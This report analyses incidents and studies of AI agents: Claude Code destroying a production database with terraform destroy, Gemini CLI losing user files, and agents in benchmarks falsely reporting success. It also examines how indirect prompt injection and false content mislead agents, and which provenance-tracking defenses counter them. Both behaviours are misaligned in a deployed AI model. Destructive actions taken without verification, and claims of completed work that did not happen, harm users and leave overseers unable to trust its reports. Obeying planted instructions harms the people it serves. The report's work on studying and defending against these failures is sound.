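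By default, the file is stored on the user's own computer. On February 26, 2026, the community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, was working on a new laptop and had left the file on his old one (Grigorev, 2026, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*). He was adding a second website to the same Terraform setup, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate.

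Terraform found no record of any infrastructure and planned to build all of it again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls expecting five or six new resources and seeing about a hundred. This plan would have been correct for an empty AWS account, so only someone who knew that the platform was already running could tell that the plan was wrong. Grigorev knew this and stopped the agent, but it was running without permission prompts and had already created some duplicates.

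He then asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it was deleting them with the AWS command-line tool, he copied an archive from the old laptop that included the original state file, and told the agent about it so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. When some duplicates proved hard to delete, the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource recorded in the state file. Its reason was that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

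| Moment | What the state file listed | What `terraform destroy` would have deleted |
|---|---|---|
| New laptop, before the first run | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the interrupted run | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The production platform | The production platform |

The agent's argument was sound for the middle row, when the state file listed the duplicates. By the time the agent ran `terraform destroy`, the file no longer listed them, so the command could not have removed them as intended. The setup mistake on the new laptop, to which Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion, explains only the duplicates. Production was safe from `terraform destroy` while its state file was missing, and the deletion became possible when that file was restored.

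### What the DataTalks.Club agent could have known

This agent could have found out much more than the one at PocketOS. It had unpacked the archive itself. Terraform can list the contents of a state file and preview what a `destroy` command will delete, and the preview would have included the course database. In the interview, Grigorev says he had told the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. His earlier post doesn't mention those instructions, and he hasn't published a log, so it is hard to say how clearly they appeared in the agent's context when it ran the command. If they were clear, the agent mainly failed to use information it had available.

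Claude Code could run commands without approval and had access to the production account, and the development and production systems shared one state file, so a single command could delete the database, the network and the servers. Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, which keeps it from going missing again. That wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because `terraform destroy` deletes everything the state file lists. He also addressed that risk directly by protecting the database against deletion and giving the new website its own Terraform project.

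The backups gave false reassurance, as they did at PocketOS. Grigorev knew that AWS saved a snapshot every night at 2 a.m., but he didn't know that deleting the database would delete its snapshots too. The AWS console listed the 2 a.m. backup as an event but showed no snapshot to restore. AWS's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. At both companies, the customer could see no recent backup, but the provider still had one. An agent that checked for backups before deleting something could make the opposite mistake and count a copy that would be deleted with the original.

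### Why a confession doesn't establish the cause

Crane asked the agent to explain the PocketOS deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't verified this or read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents the reply as the agent "on the record, in writing," and many news reports called it a confession.

A log would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume, so those parts of the reply can be checked. The statement that it guessed is harder to check because it describes the agent's reasoning before the deletion. The model wrote it afterward, in answer to a question that made clear something had gone wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt such explanations. A language model has no access to the internal processes that produced its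 output. Asking for an explanation can influence what the model decides. The model may also produce a coherent but false account because it tends to agree with the user or make things up.

Experiments support these doubts, although none tested an agent that had just deleted a database. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three older models explained wrong actions that another agent had taken. They fluently justified 16 to 19 of the 20 actions and cited correct numbers. An explanation can therefore match every figure in a log and still be misleading. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested models' reports about their own condition, such as "I'm uncertain," and found that changing the wording could shift the reports even when the condition stayed the same.

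Models' explanations may also be least reliable when their answers are wrong, which is when the explanations matter most. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested models on judging whether two records describe the same thing, a task close to the one agents got wrong in these incidents. The models' explanations were only weakly faithful to how they had decided, and sometimes even less faithful when the answer was wrong.

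*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that models' explanations of their answers helped other models predict what the explaining models would do in similar cases. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. So an agent's account of its own mistake is a useful source of hypotheses. The PocketOS reply suggests that the agent misunderstood how far the deletion would reach, which fits the way Railway separates volumes from volume instances. But the agent would have written much the same reply if it had simply copied the wrong ID.

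The record of what the agent received and did is a better place to look for the cause. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) proposes a method for tracing an action back to the parts of that record that drove it. In its example, a customer asks for an update on a late shipment, and the agent issues a refund because of a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned good feedback. For a deletion, an investigator could also restart the agent several times from the step before, in a copy of the system, with the line "This volume holds the production database" added. The missing label probably mattered if the agent usually stopped, but a label would not have been enough if it usually deleted the volume anyway.

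## Whether an action took effect

An agent that picks the right resource still has to find out whether its action worked. An accurate response to a write may not show this, because it may confirm less than the agent infers. For example, if an agent asks a payment service to refund $80 to a customer's card, the response may be accurate without confirming that the refund took effect.

| What has happened | What the agent may receive | What can still go wrong |
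|---|---|---|
| The service received the request | "Request received" | The service may reject it because the purchase is too old |
| The service accepted the request | A refund number and the status "pending" | The bank may refuse the refund because the card is closed |
| The service made the change | The status "refunded" | A colleague may reverse the refund by mistake |
| The change is still in place | "Refunded," from a new lookup the next day | The refund may be reversed after the lookup |

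An agent that closes a refund case after seeing "request received" assumes the service will accept the request. If it tells the customer that the money has been returned while the status is still "pending," it mistakes acceptance for completion. If it never checks again after seeing "refunded," it assumes the refund won't be reversed.

### A timeout after a completed payment

Sometimes no response arrives at all. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana describe the response and the effect as separate channels in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), which means that one can fail while the other works. This is how a customer can pay twice:

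1. The agent sends a request to charge a card $80.
2. The service charges the card, but the network loses its reply.
3. After 30 seconds, the harness reports a timeout.
4. The agent takes the timeout for a failure and sends the request again.
5. The service treats the request as a new purchase and charges another $80.

Retrying would have been right if the service had never received the original request. The agent gets the same timeout either way.

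| What happened to the original request | Payments if the agent retries | Payments if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It never reached the service | 1 | 0 |
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | 2 | 1 |
| The service is still working on it | 2 | 1, after a delay |

An idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognize a repeated request, makes retrying valid in every row of the table. The harness creates a key for the payment and sends it with the original request, and the service stores the key with the result. When a retry arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without charging the card again. If the service never received the original request, it processes the retry as usual.

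The guarantee holds only if the retry has the same key and details as the original and arrives while the service still stores the key (Liu, Liu and Lu, *RetryBench*, 2026). The paper's simulated service stores keys for 24 hours, so a retry two days later could charge the card again.

How the harness creates the key also matters. Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the current block of time. If the software recomputes the key for a retry in the next block, the key changes and the service could carry out the action twice. If a customer wants to make two payments of the same amount in the same block, both would get the same key, and the service would carry out only one. Creating a key once for each intended payment and saving it avoids both problems.

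### How much keys help

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Li caused a fault during a write and then counted the actions that had actually happened. Originally, only billing and one social network accepted keys. Li then changed the services so that every write that could create a duplicate accepted one. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate for four of the models.

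| What happened to the write | Few writes accept keys | All accept keys | All accept keys, and the harness adds them and checks before retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| It succeeded, but the service returned an error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| It was still in progress at the timeout | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

In the last row, the agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check anything. Only a key on the original request can prevent that duplicate.

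These faults were introduced deliberately, so the rates don't measure how often agents duplicate actions in normal use. Agents did use keys when they could, attaching them in 98% of the episodes with a fault when keys were available everywhere. In 432 cases, an agent resent a slow request with its original key, and none of these produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the original request or changed it for the retry.

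A model can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and, in some trials, an unrelated one. Luna retried with the valid key in all 40 trials where it saw only that key, but in only 10 of 40 where the unrelated key was labeled a "candidate recovery key" in the prompt. Two other GPT-5.6 models did not make this mistake. As with version numbers, having the harness supply the key is safer.

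The harness can cause duplicates too. Many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout, without telling the model. When Li added this behavior, the share of episodes in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

### Reading back after a write

Without a key, an agent can check whether the action took effect before retrying, for example by looking up the customer's recent payments. If the $80 charge is there, the agent can stop. The six strongest models in Li's study usually checked after a timeout, and they created a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes in which the reply got lost. Two weaker models created one in 18% of such episodes.

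An empty list is harder to interpret because many services answer reads from replicas, which are copies of the database that receive each change after a delay. A replica that is two minutes behind won't show a payment from one minute ago. Among agents that read back after a lost reply, the duplicate rate was 13.4% on services with delayed reads and 0.8% on services with up-to-date reads.

Even a current read can come too early if the service is still processing the request. Suppose a payment goes through 90 seconds after the agent requests it and takes another two minutes to reach the replica. An agent that gets a timeout at 30 seconds and waits out the two-minute delay will check at 150 seconds, find nothing and pay again, because the payment doesn't become visible until 210 seconds. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a slow request created a duplicate. Nearly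 all were using services with delayed reads, and they counted the delay from the error instead of from when the request would take effect, which they didn't know.

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem unless there is a limit on how long a request can take. Suppose a policy always completes a lost payment within $T$ seconds of the timeout. To do so, it must send another request within that time. Now suppose the original request is only slow, and takes effect more than $T + \lambda$ seconds after the timeout, where $\lambda$ is the replica's delay. Everything the agent can read during those $T$ seconds is the same as if the request had been lost, so it sends a second request and the customer pays twice. This is another case of aliasing, because a retry without a key is valid if the original request was lost but invalid if it was slow.

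Waiting before checking whether an action took effect works well when there is a known limit on how long a request can take. When slow requests always took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes, plus any replica delay, before checking completed every action exactly once in 99% of episodes. When slow requests took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour reduced that to 84%, and episodes averaged 50 minutes. When idempotency keys were supported everywhere and the harness added them, the success rate was 94%, and episodes averaged a minute and a half.

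Agents created duplicates at a rate of 13% when they had no way to read back, compared with 28% with current reads and 31% with delayed ones. Without reads, the stronger models usually asked a human operator. That operator was simulated and knew exactly what had happened, but a real one might be looking at the same delayed list.

The check also has to cover everything the action was meant to achieve. Mansoor and colleagues give the example of an invoice that exists but lacks required fields, which would pass a check for existence alone. Designers can easily leave something out, as their own condition for another task shows. The task is to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, but the condition covers only the account's status and activation time, so it would hold even if the customer had received two messages. Their checker can return "unknown" as well as true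 or false, so a delayed read doesn't have to count as a failure.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

Gemini CLI is Google's command-line agent for coding. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the loss of a user's files to July 21, 2025. The user, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta, was trying out the agent in a test folder. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells Gupta's account, and Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, adds a detail from the transcript, the folder listing in step 4:

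1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename that folder, and proposed creating a new one and moving the files there.
2. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.
3. The agent moved the files to the folder that didn't exist. By Gupta's account, Windows treated the folder's name as a new name for each file, so each file overwrote the one before.
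4. The agent listed the original folder, found no files and reported that this stage was complete.
5. Gupta couldn't find the files and asked the agent to undo the move, which it couldn't do.

Step 3 is uncertain. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, a commenter quotes Gupta's caveat that the analysis was written with AI help and "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command. Another commenter points out that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name at once. It also normally asks before overwriting a file, unless the command runs from a script. The explanation could still be right if the agent used a script to move the files one at a time.

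The mistake in step 4 is the same however the files disappeared. The source folder would be empty whether the move had succeeded or the files had been overwritten somewhere else, so the agent needed to check the destination. It had tried to create the new folder outside the project folder, where it told Gupta that security limits kept it from searching. If so, it couldn't confirm that the new folder existed and had no good reason to move everything there.

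Reading back after all the moves would also have been too late. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a Cursor user reports a similar loss on a Mac. An agent's script used a feature of one command-line shell in another that didn't support it, so it gave about 883 photos the same name, and only the last one survived. Counting the files afterward would have shown that photos were missing, but it wouldn't have brought them back. A rename command set not to overwrite existing files would have prevented the loss.

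### A change that was silently undone

A successful check right after a change can't show that the change will last. *Global Coherence* tests this in a simulated phone company, τ²-bench Telecom, where the customer controls the phone and the agent controls the account. In three tasks, Heng had the simulation quietly reverse a change the agent had made to the account. Heng ran 15 episodes with each kind of harness.

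| What the harness did | Average score |
|---|---|
| No checks | 0.00 |
| Checked company policy whenever the agent tried to change something | 0.07 |
| Also checked that the agent's information was current, watched completed changes and sent one notice if a change was undone | 1.00 |

A score of 0.07 corresponds to one success in 15. The policy checks couldn't help because the original change was allowed, and nothing prompted the agent to look at the account again. After the notice, the agent redid the change in all 15 episodes, although the harness didn't force it to.

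Only the last group of agents learned about the reversal, so the result shows that agents can repair an undone change once they know about it. Heng notes that any program that kept track of the intended result would do as well as this harness. The study doesn't measure how often such reversals happen. A real harness would need to distinguish a mistake from a deliberate reversal, such as a customer canceling an upgrade, before prompting an agent to restore the change.

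### Agents that claim a success they did not achieve

Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they duplicated an action. Agents also report success when the intended change never happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this "false success" and measures it in 9,876 published customer service runs by eight model families.

Advani used word patterns to sort the agents' final messages from the 1,730 runs that left the database in the wrong state. In 36% of these runs, the agent claimed to have completed the action. In 44%, it said it couldn't, asked for confirmation or passed the case to a person. The rest were unclear. Human labels agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200. These false claims of success occurred in about 6% of all runs.

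The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's reasoning often contained arguments that an action should have worked instead of a check of whether it had. The share was about 45% to 48% for airline and retail tasks but 3% for telecom tasks, in which the customer can also check the result. This suggests that an independent check discourages false claims, but the telecom figure comes from a single test with 15 false successes, and the tasks differ in other ways.

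Advani also examined 1,879 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. Agents had marked 75.8% of these runs as successful. This figure covers only two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old.

Other studies find false claims in very different work:

- In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents designing 3D objects in a single attempt declared 153 of 156 attempts done. In 22 of them, the object was a valid shape but failed at least one requirement.
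- In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. An agent that misread the task wrote tests with the same mistake, so passing them confirmed the misreading. Two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, and the other models in at most 37%.
- *VAmoS Bench* (2026) compared what voice agents told callers with what they had done. A conservative review of 1,290 failed criteria found at least 27 clear mismatches, spread across 10 of the 11 agents.

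A company could have another language model review each run, but this worked poorly in Advani's tests. Advani scored reviewers by how often they rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the customer service runs, the best of five models scored 0.64, and giving reviewers the full task specification didn't raise that score. The reviewers tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier that Advani trained on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

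When the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. Advani compares this with 13% for the best language model, but the comparison is unfair. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample and 45% of the language model's. Even a perfect reviewer that flagged 10% of the language model's sample could have caught only about 22% of its false successes.

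On AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best language model 0.54. The task was to separate false claims of success from failures the agent had admitted, which the agent's own status report already does. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well either can find false claims of success among true ones.

The classifier also depends on wording specific to the business it was trained on. Its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the classifier and the language models in 20% to 25% of cases. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends checking the agent's claim directly against the system, which is how the benchmark identified the failures.

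## When the source of a statement is lost or falsified

Other people write much of what an agent reads. Suppose the agent cleaning up snapshots reads "Backups from before March can go." It may act on this if the user wrote it in the request, but not if a stranger wrote it in an email. The agent has to know where the sentence came from because the wording is the same in both cases.

### One stream of text

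A harness keeps the conversation as a list of messages and gives each one a role, such as "user" or "tool." Before every reply, it joins them into a single string for the model (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The string marks each message's role, and developers train models to give users' instructions more weight than text from tools. But the markers are also text, and the model has to work out from them how much authority each sentence has.

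Roles are also too coarse. If one search returns the company's retention policy and a customer's email, both have the role "tool," although the agent must obey only the policy. Ignoring every instruction in a tool response wouldn't work either. When a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do app, the tool response contains the instructions the user wants it to follow.

Compaction can remove even the roles, because a summary may merge the user's words with text from a document. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes changing the model so that it receives the origin of each piece of text from the application as a separate signal.

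An agent that loses track of where a statement came from can cause harm in two ways. It may obey an instruction that someone planted in material it processes, such as an email that reads "forward this file to me." Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Even an agent that takes orders only from its user may also believe a false claim, such as an email that reads "we have changed banks."

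### How often planted instructions work

AI companies have made rapid progress against planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to the company's automated attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The lower figure matches the 3.77% attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July results on a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

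| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks, per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| OpenAI's automated attacks, per attempt | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, one attempt | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

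The two tests use different attacks, so the table doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 is more resistant. The rates come from attacks designed to succeed, so they don't measure the risk from an ordinary email.

An attacker can send many emails, so the number of attempts matters. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real attempts are probably not independent. Against Opus 5, 15 independent attempts at 0.2% each would succeed at least once about 3% of the time, compared with 2% in the test.

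The success rate of attacks also depends on the kind of agent. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. A result is therefore most useful to a company when it comes from an agent like its own.

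### False content without instructions

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model believes false information, which none of these figures measures. A program placed between agents and their search tool replaced some of the ten passages in each result with false ones, which contained no commands. The agents then judged whether claims were true, and could decline to give a verdict.

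| False passages among the ten | Wrong verdicts, average of five older models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 40.2% |
| 3 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 57.9% |

With five false passages, five newer models gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average, from 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These rates exclude cases where the agent declined to give a verdict. The agents had no independent source, so they couldn't always have found the truth, but they could have declined more often.

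An agent that can't judge the source of a statement may judge its tone instead. In a smaller experiment, agents rejected 14.5% of true claims when they were worded cautiously and 6.8% of the same claims when they were worded confidently. This is weak evidence because the percentages work out to only about ten errors and five errors.

The researchers also inserted fake papers that cited one another into a literature search. The newer models followed these citations in 72.7% of runs. Models that resisted false claims weren't necessarily better at avoiding the fake papers. Sonnet 4.6 gave the fewest wrong verdicts but still followed the fake citations in 58% of runs.

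Two simple defenses reduced the number of false claims that agents accepted, but they also made agents reject good results.

| Defense | Successful attacks with false claims | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 83% |
| Filter out statistically unusual text | 22% | 48% |
| Prompt the agent to scrutinize tool results | 14% | 54% |
| Both | 16% | 58% |

Oddly, agents completed more tasks with both defenses than with either alone. The researchers call this part of the study preliminary, and the exact percentages are probably rough, but the loss of at least 25 percentage points is still large enough to take seriously.

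### Tools that behave well at first

An agent usually can't see how an outside tool works, so it may come to trust the tool after a few good results. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,970 test episodes around this problem. In each one, an agent makes three trial calls and then proposes a final call with real effects. A malicious tool seems plausible during the trial calls and does harm only at the final call. The episodes also include safe counterparts to the malicious tools, with the same interface.

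The researchers compared methods for deciding whether the final call should go ahead. Their own method, VISTA-Guard, trains a small model to decide from a structured record. The record gives the number of warnings, inconsistencies and changed identifiers in the trial calls, and lists the main features of the final call.

| Judge | Malicious calls accepted | Normal calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, shown the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
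| VISTA-Guard | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| VISTA-Guard, on unfamiliar kinds of tools | 2.4% | 25.5% |

GPT-5.4 had no training on these episodes, so its poor result doesn't show that large models are unsuited to the job. The history clearly contained useful evidence, because when a version of VISTA-Guard based on Llama 3.1 was given only the final call, it rejected 89.0% of normal calls, up from 18.8%.

Malicious calls would be much rarer in practice. If one call in 1,000 were malicious, only about 2% of VISTA-Guard's rejections would be correct, even at its better error rates. VISTA-Guard also depends on a malicious tool leaving traces, such as a file checksum that changes when it shouldn't. One that left none would look the same as a safe tool until the final call, which is another case of aliasing.

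### Keeping the source attached

*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) contrasts two approaches to planted instructions. Content scanning looks for suspicious text and removes it. Provenance tracking labels text by its source and restricts what text from untrusted sources can trigger, so it doesn't need to detect an attack.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, splits the work between two models. One writes a plan from the user's request, while the other reads untrusted data but can't call tools (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). A program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks it before every tool call.

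FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, works in a similar way. It can label each piece of data trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$). Anything made from two pieces of data $x$ and $y$ gets the combined label

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad \text{where } T \sqcup U = U.$$

One untrusted ingredient therefore makes the whole result untrusted. Suppose a company pays suppliers through a service that identifies recipients by email address:

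1. A user asks the agent to show the payment address on Northgate's latest invoice and then pay Northgate $1,200. The harness labels the request trusted.
2. The agent fetches the invoice from an email. Anyone can send an email, so the harness labels the text untrusted, stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to extract the address. The harness stores the answer in another untrusted variable.
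4. The planning model puts that variable in its reply, and the harness fills in the address for the user to read. The policy allows this because displaying text doesn't change anything.
5. If the planning model also uses the variable as the recipient of the payment, the harness refuses, because the policy requires a trusted recipient.
6. The planning model can instead look up Northgate in the company's supplier database, which the harness labels trusted, and pay the address listed there.

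The planning model never reads the email, so instructions in the email can't change the plan. If the model opened the variable, the harness would treat all of the model's later output as untrusted and refuse even the payment in step 6, since the email might have influenced the decision to pay.

To plan some tasks, the planning model must learn something from the email, such as whether it contains an invoice. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, and a policy can allow the planning model to act on that answer. An email written to deceive can still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no is too short to carry a new instruction.

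Under the labeling rule, a compaction summary that combines the user's request with text from a web page is untrusted as a whole, so an agent working from it couldn't make a payment. Keeping the user's exact words outside the summary avoids this, and also prevents compaction from dropping a rule the user stated.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated workplaces and accounts. An ordinary agent carried out planted instructions 152 times. With the policy checks, neither FIDES nor the ordinary agent carried out any. The benchmark's automatic scoring still counted a few attacks as successful, but the researchers reviewed these by hand and found that none breached the policy.

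The checks were expensive. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

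Average completion across the four settings fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES with checks. About 24 of those 34 points were lost before the checks were turned on, so most of the drop came from GPT-4o's difficulty working with hidden variables. That part should shrink as models improve. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

A better model can't recover every task, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

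Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the comparison with an unprotected agent is unfair, because companies usually require a person to approve such an agent's consequential actions. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, adds to FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to approve a piece of text, so that a user can vouch once for an email listing ten tasks instead of approving ten tool calls. PRUDENTIA improved on FIDES by up to 9% in tasks completed without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions. However, a user who vouches for an email also vouches for any instruction in it that they didn't notice.

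*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller drop in task completion with a more recent design, which checks each tool call just before it runs. The system traces whether untrusted or secret data could have reached the call and compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorizes. Across eight benchmarks, its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an unprotected agent. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14.

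The tested version is more permissive than the one the security proofs cover, since it can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked. The full guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the version that showed low overhead. The proofs also cover only the data flows that the tools' schemas describe.

### What a label can't establish

A label records where a statement came from, so a correctly labeled statement can still be false. If Northgate changed its payment address last month and nobody updated the supplier database, every label is correct, the policy allows the payment, and step 6 sends $1,200 to the old address. FIDES and CaMeL also assume that the tools are trustworthy, so a malicious tool of the kind Yan and colleagues studied could return false data with a trusted label.

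False content can also get around the policy through the user. In step 4, the user sees the address from the email. If it is fraudulent and the user copies it into a new payment request, the harness receives it in a trusted message and allows the payment. The harness could show the address's source and the different address in the supplier database, but the user would still have to find out which is right, for example by calling Northgate on a number that didn't come from the email.

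Hiding untrusted text can also deprive a model of information it needs. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change a user's password if the account shows a suspicious transaction. In a run that Costa and colleagues describe, FIDES showed the model the amounts and dates but hid the subject lines, because an attacker could have written them. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The benchmark counted the task as completed, and the action broke no policy, but the subject line might have shown that the payment was the user's rent.

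## Testing whether actions rest on established facts

Many tests of agents score only the final state of the system, so they would accept a password change even if the agent never read what the suspicious payment was for. *Agent-Diff* (2026), for example, compares the system before and after a run and checks whether the expected change occurred. This catches side effects, such as an unrelated deletion, but it doesn't show whether the agent had learned enough to justify the change.

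### A correct refund based on the wrong charge

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two charges, C1 and C2. A customer asks for a refund of C2, which the company allows if C2 is a duplicate, is still refundable and matches the requested amount. Suppose the agent looks up only C1, sees a charge of $49.99 and refunds $49.99 on C2.

| What is true of C2 | What the agent has read | Effect of the refund |
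|---|---|---|
| It duplicates C1 | C1 was for $49.99 | The customer gets the right refund |
| It paid for a second item at the same price | C1 was for $49.99 | The customer gets the second item free |
| A colleague has already refunded it | C1 was for $49.99 | The company pays the refund twice |

If C2 is a duplicate, a test that compares final states gives the agent a full score. But the agent would have sent the same refund in the other two situations, so it succeeded only because of facts it hadn't checked.

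*Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a similar gap in a run on an airline benchmark. The agent canceled a booking and received a perfect score, although it skipped looking up the booking again to confirm the cancellation. The paper's tool, AgentPex, extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the run's log against them. Across 424 customer service runs, the paper found rule violations that scoring the outcome alone had missed.

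Final scores can also hide why an agent failed. Soni (2026) points out in *ToolFailBench* that an agent that never calls a necessary tool can get the same score as one that calls it and ignores the result.

### How SafeActBench scores a run

In October 2026, Lin and colleagues published SafeActBench, which tests the steps between evidence and action. It has 656 cases from six areas of work, including customer service, infrastructure and healthcare. Each case lists the facts that the agent must establish before it acts. The agent sees the task and the tools but not the list. Cases that require investigation need about six or seven lookups on average.

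The scoring program keeps an evidence ledger, which records each fact along with the lookup that produced it and the thing it describes. Reading $49.99 on C1 establishes the amount of C1 and leaves the amount of C2 unknown, even if the two are equal. For an action $a$ with a set of required facts $\mathcal{R}(a)$, the rule is

$$\text{Supported}(a) \iff \text{every } r \in \mathcal{R}(a) \text{ is established before } a.$$

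The program also checks the action's target, its arguments and the order of the steps. If a refund returns the number R42 and the agent must then quote it to the customer, a message with another refund's number fails. No language model acts as a judge, and the program doesn't read the agent's reasoning.

Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in its developer's own harness and in a shared one called Inspect, which makes ten configurations. Each configuration attempted every case three times.

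| Task | Cases | Best score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a proposed action from a fixed description | 86 | 97.7% | 77.9% |
| Investigate, then correctly take no action | 175 | 72.6% | 34.3% |
| Investigate, then take one action | 131 | 61.1% | 31.3% |
| Carry out a chain of actions | 132 | 65.2% | 12.1% |
| Carry out actions that branch and rejoin | 132 | 65.9% | 34.1% |

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the best overall score, 67.2%, and GLM-5.2 in its developer's harness, ZCode, had the lowest, 37.7%. But GLM in ZCode was also one of two configurations that reached 97.7% at judging proposed actions, so a company that tested only its agent's judgment would have seen no difference between the strongest configuration and the weakest.

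Because the judging cases differ from the others, Lin and colleagues also compared judging and acting on the same 100 single-action cases, using three configurations of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. The agents judged 95% to 99% of the cases correctly when they were given all the evidence and a proposed action, but succeeded in 28% to 52% when they had to collect the evidence and carry out the action themselves.

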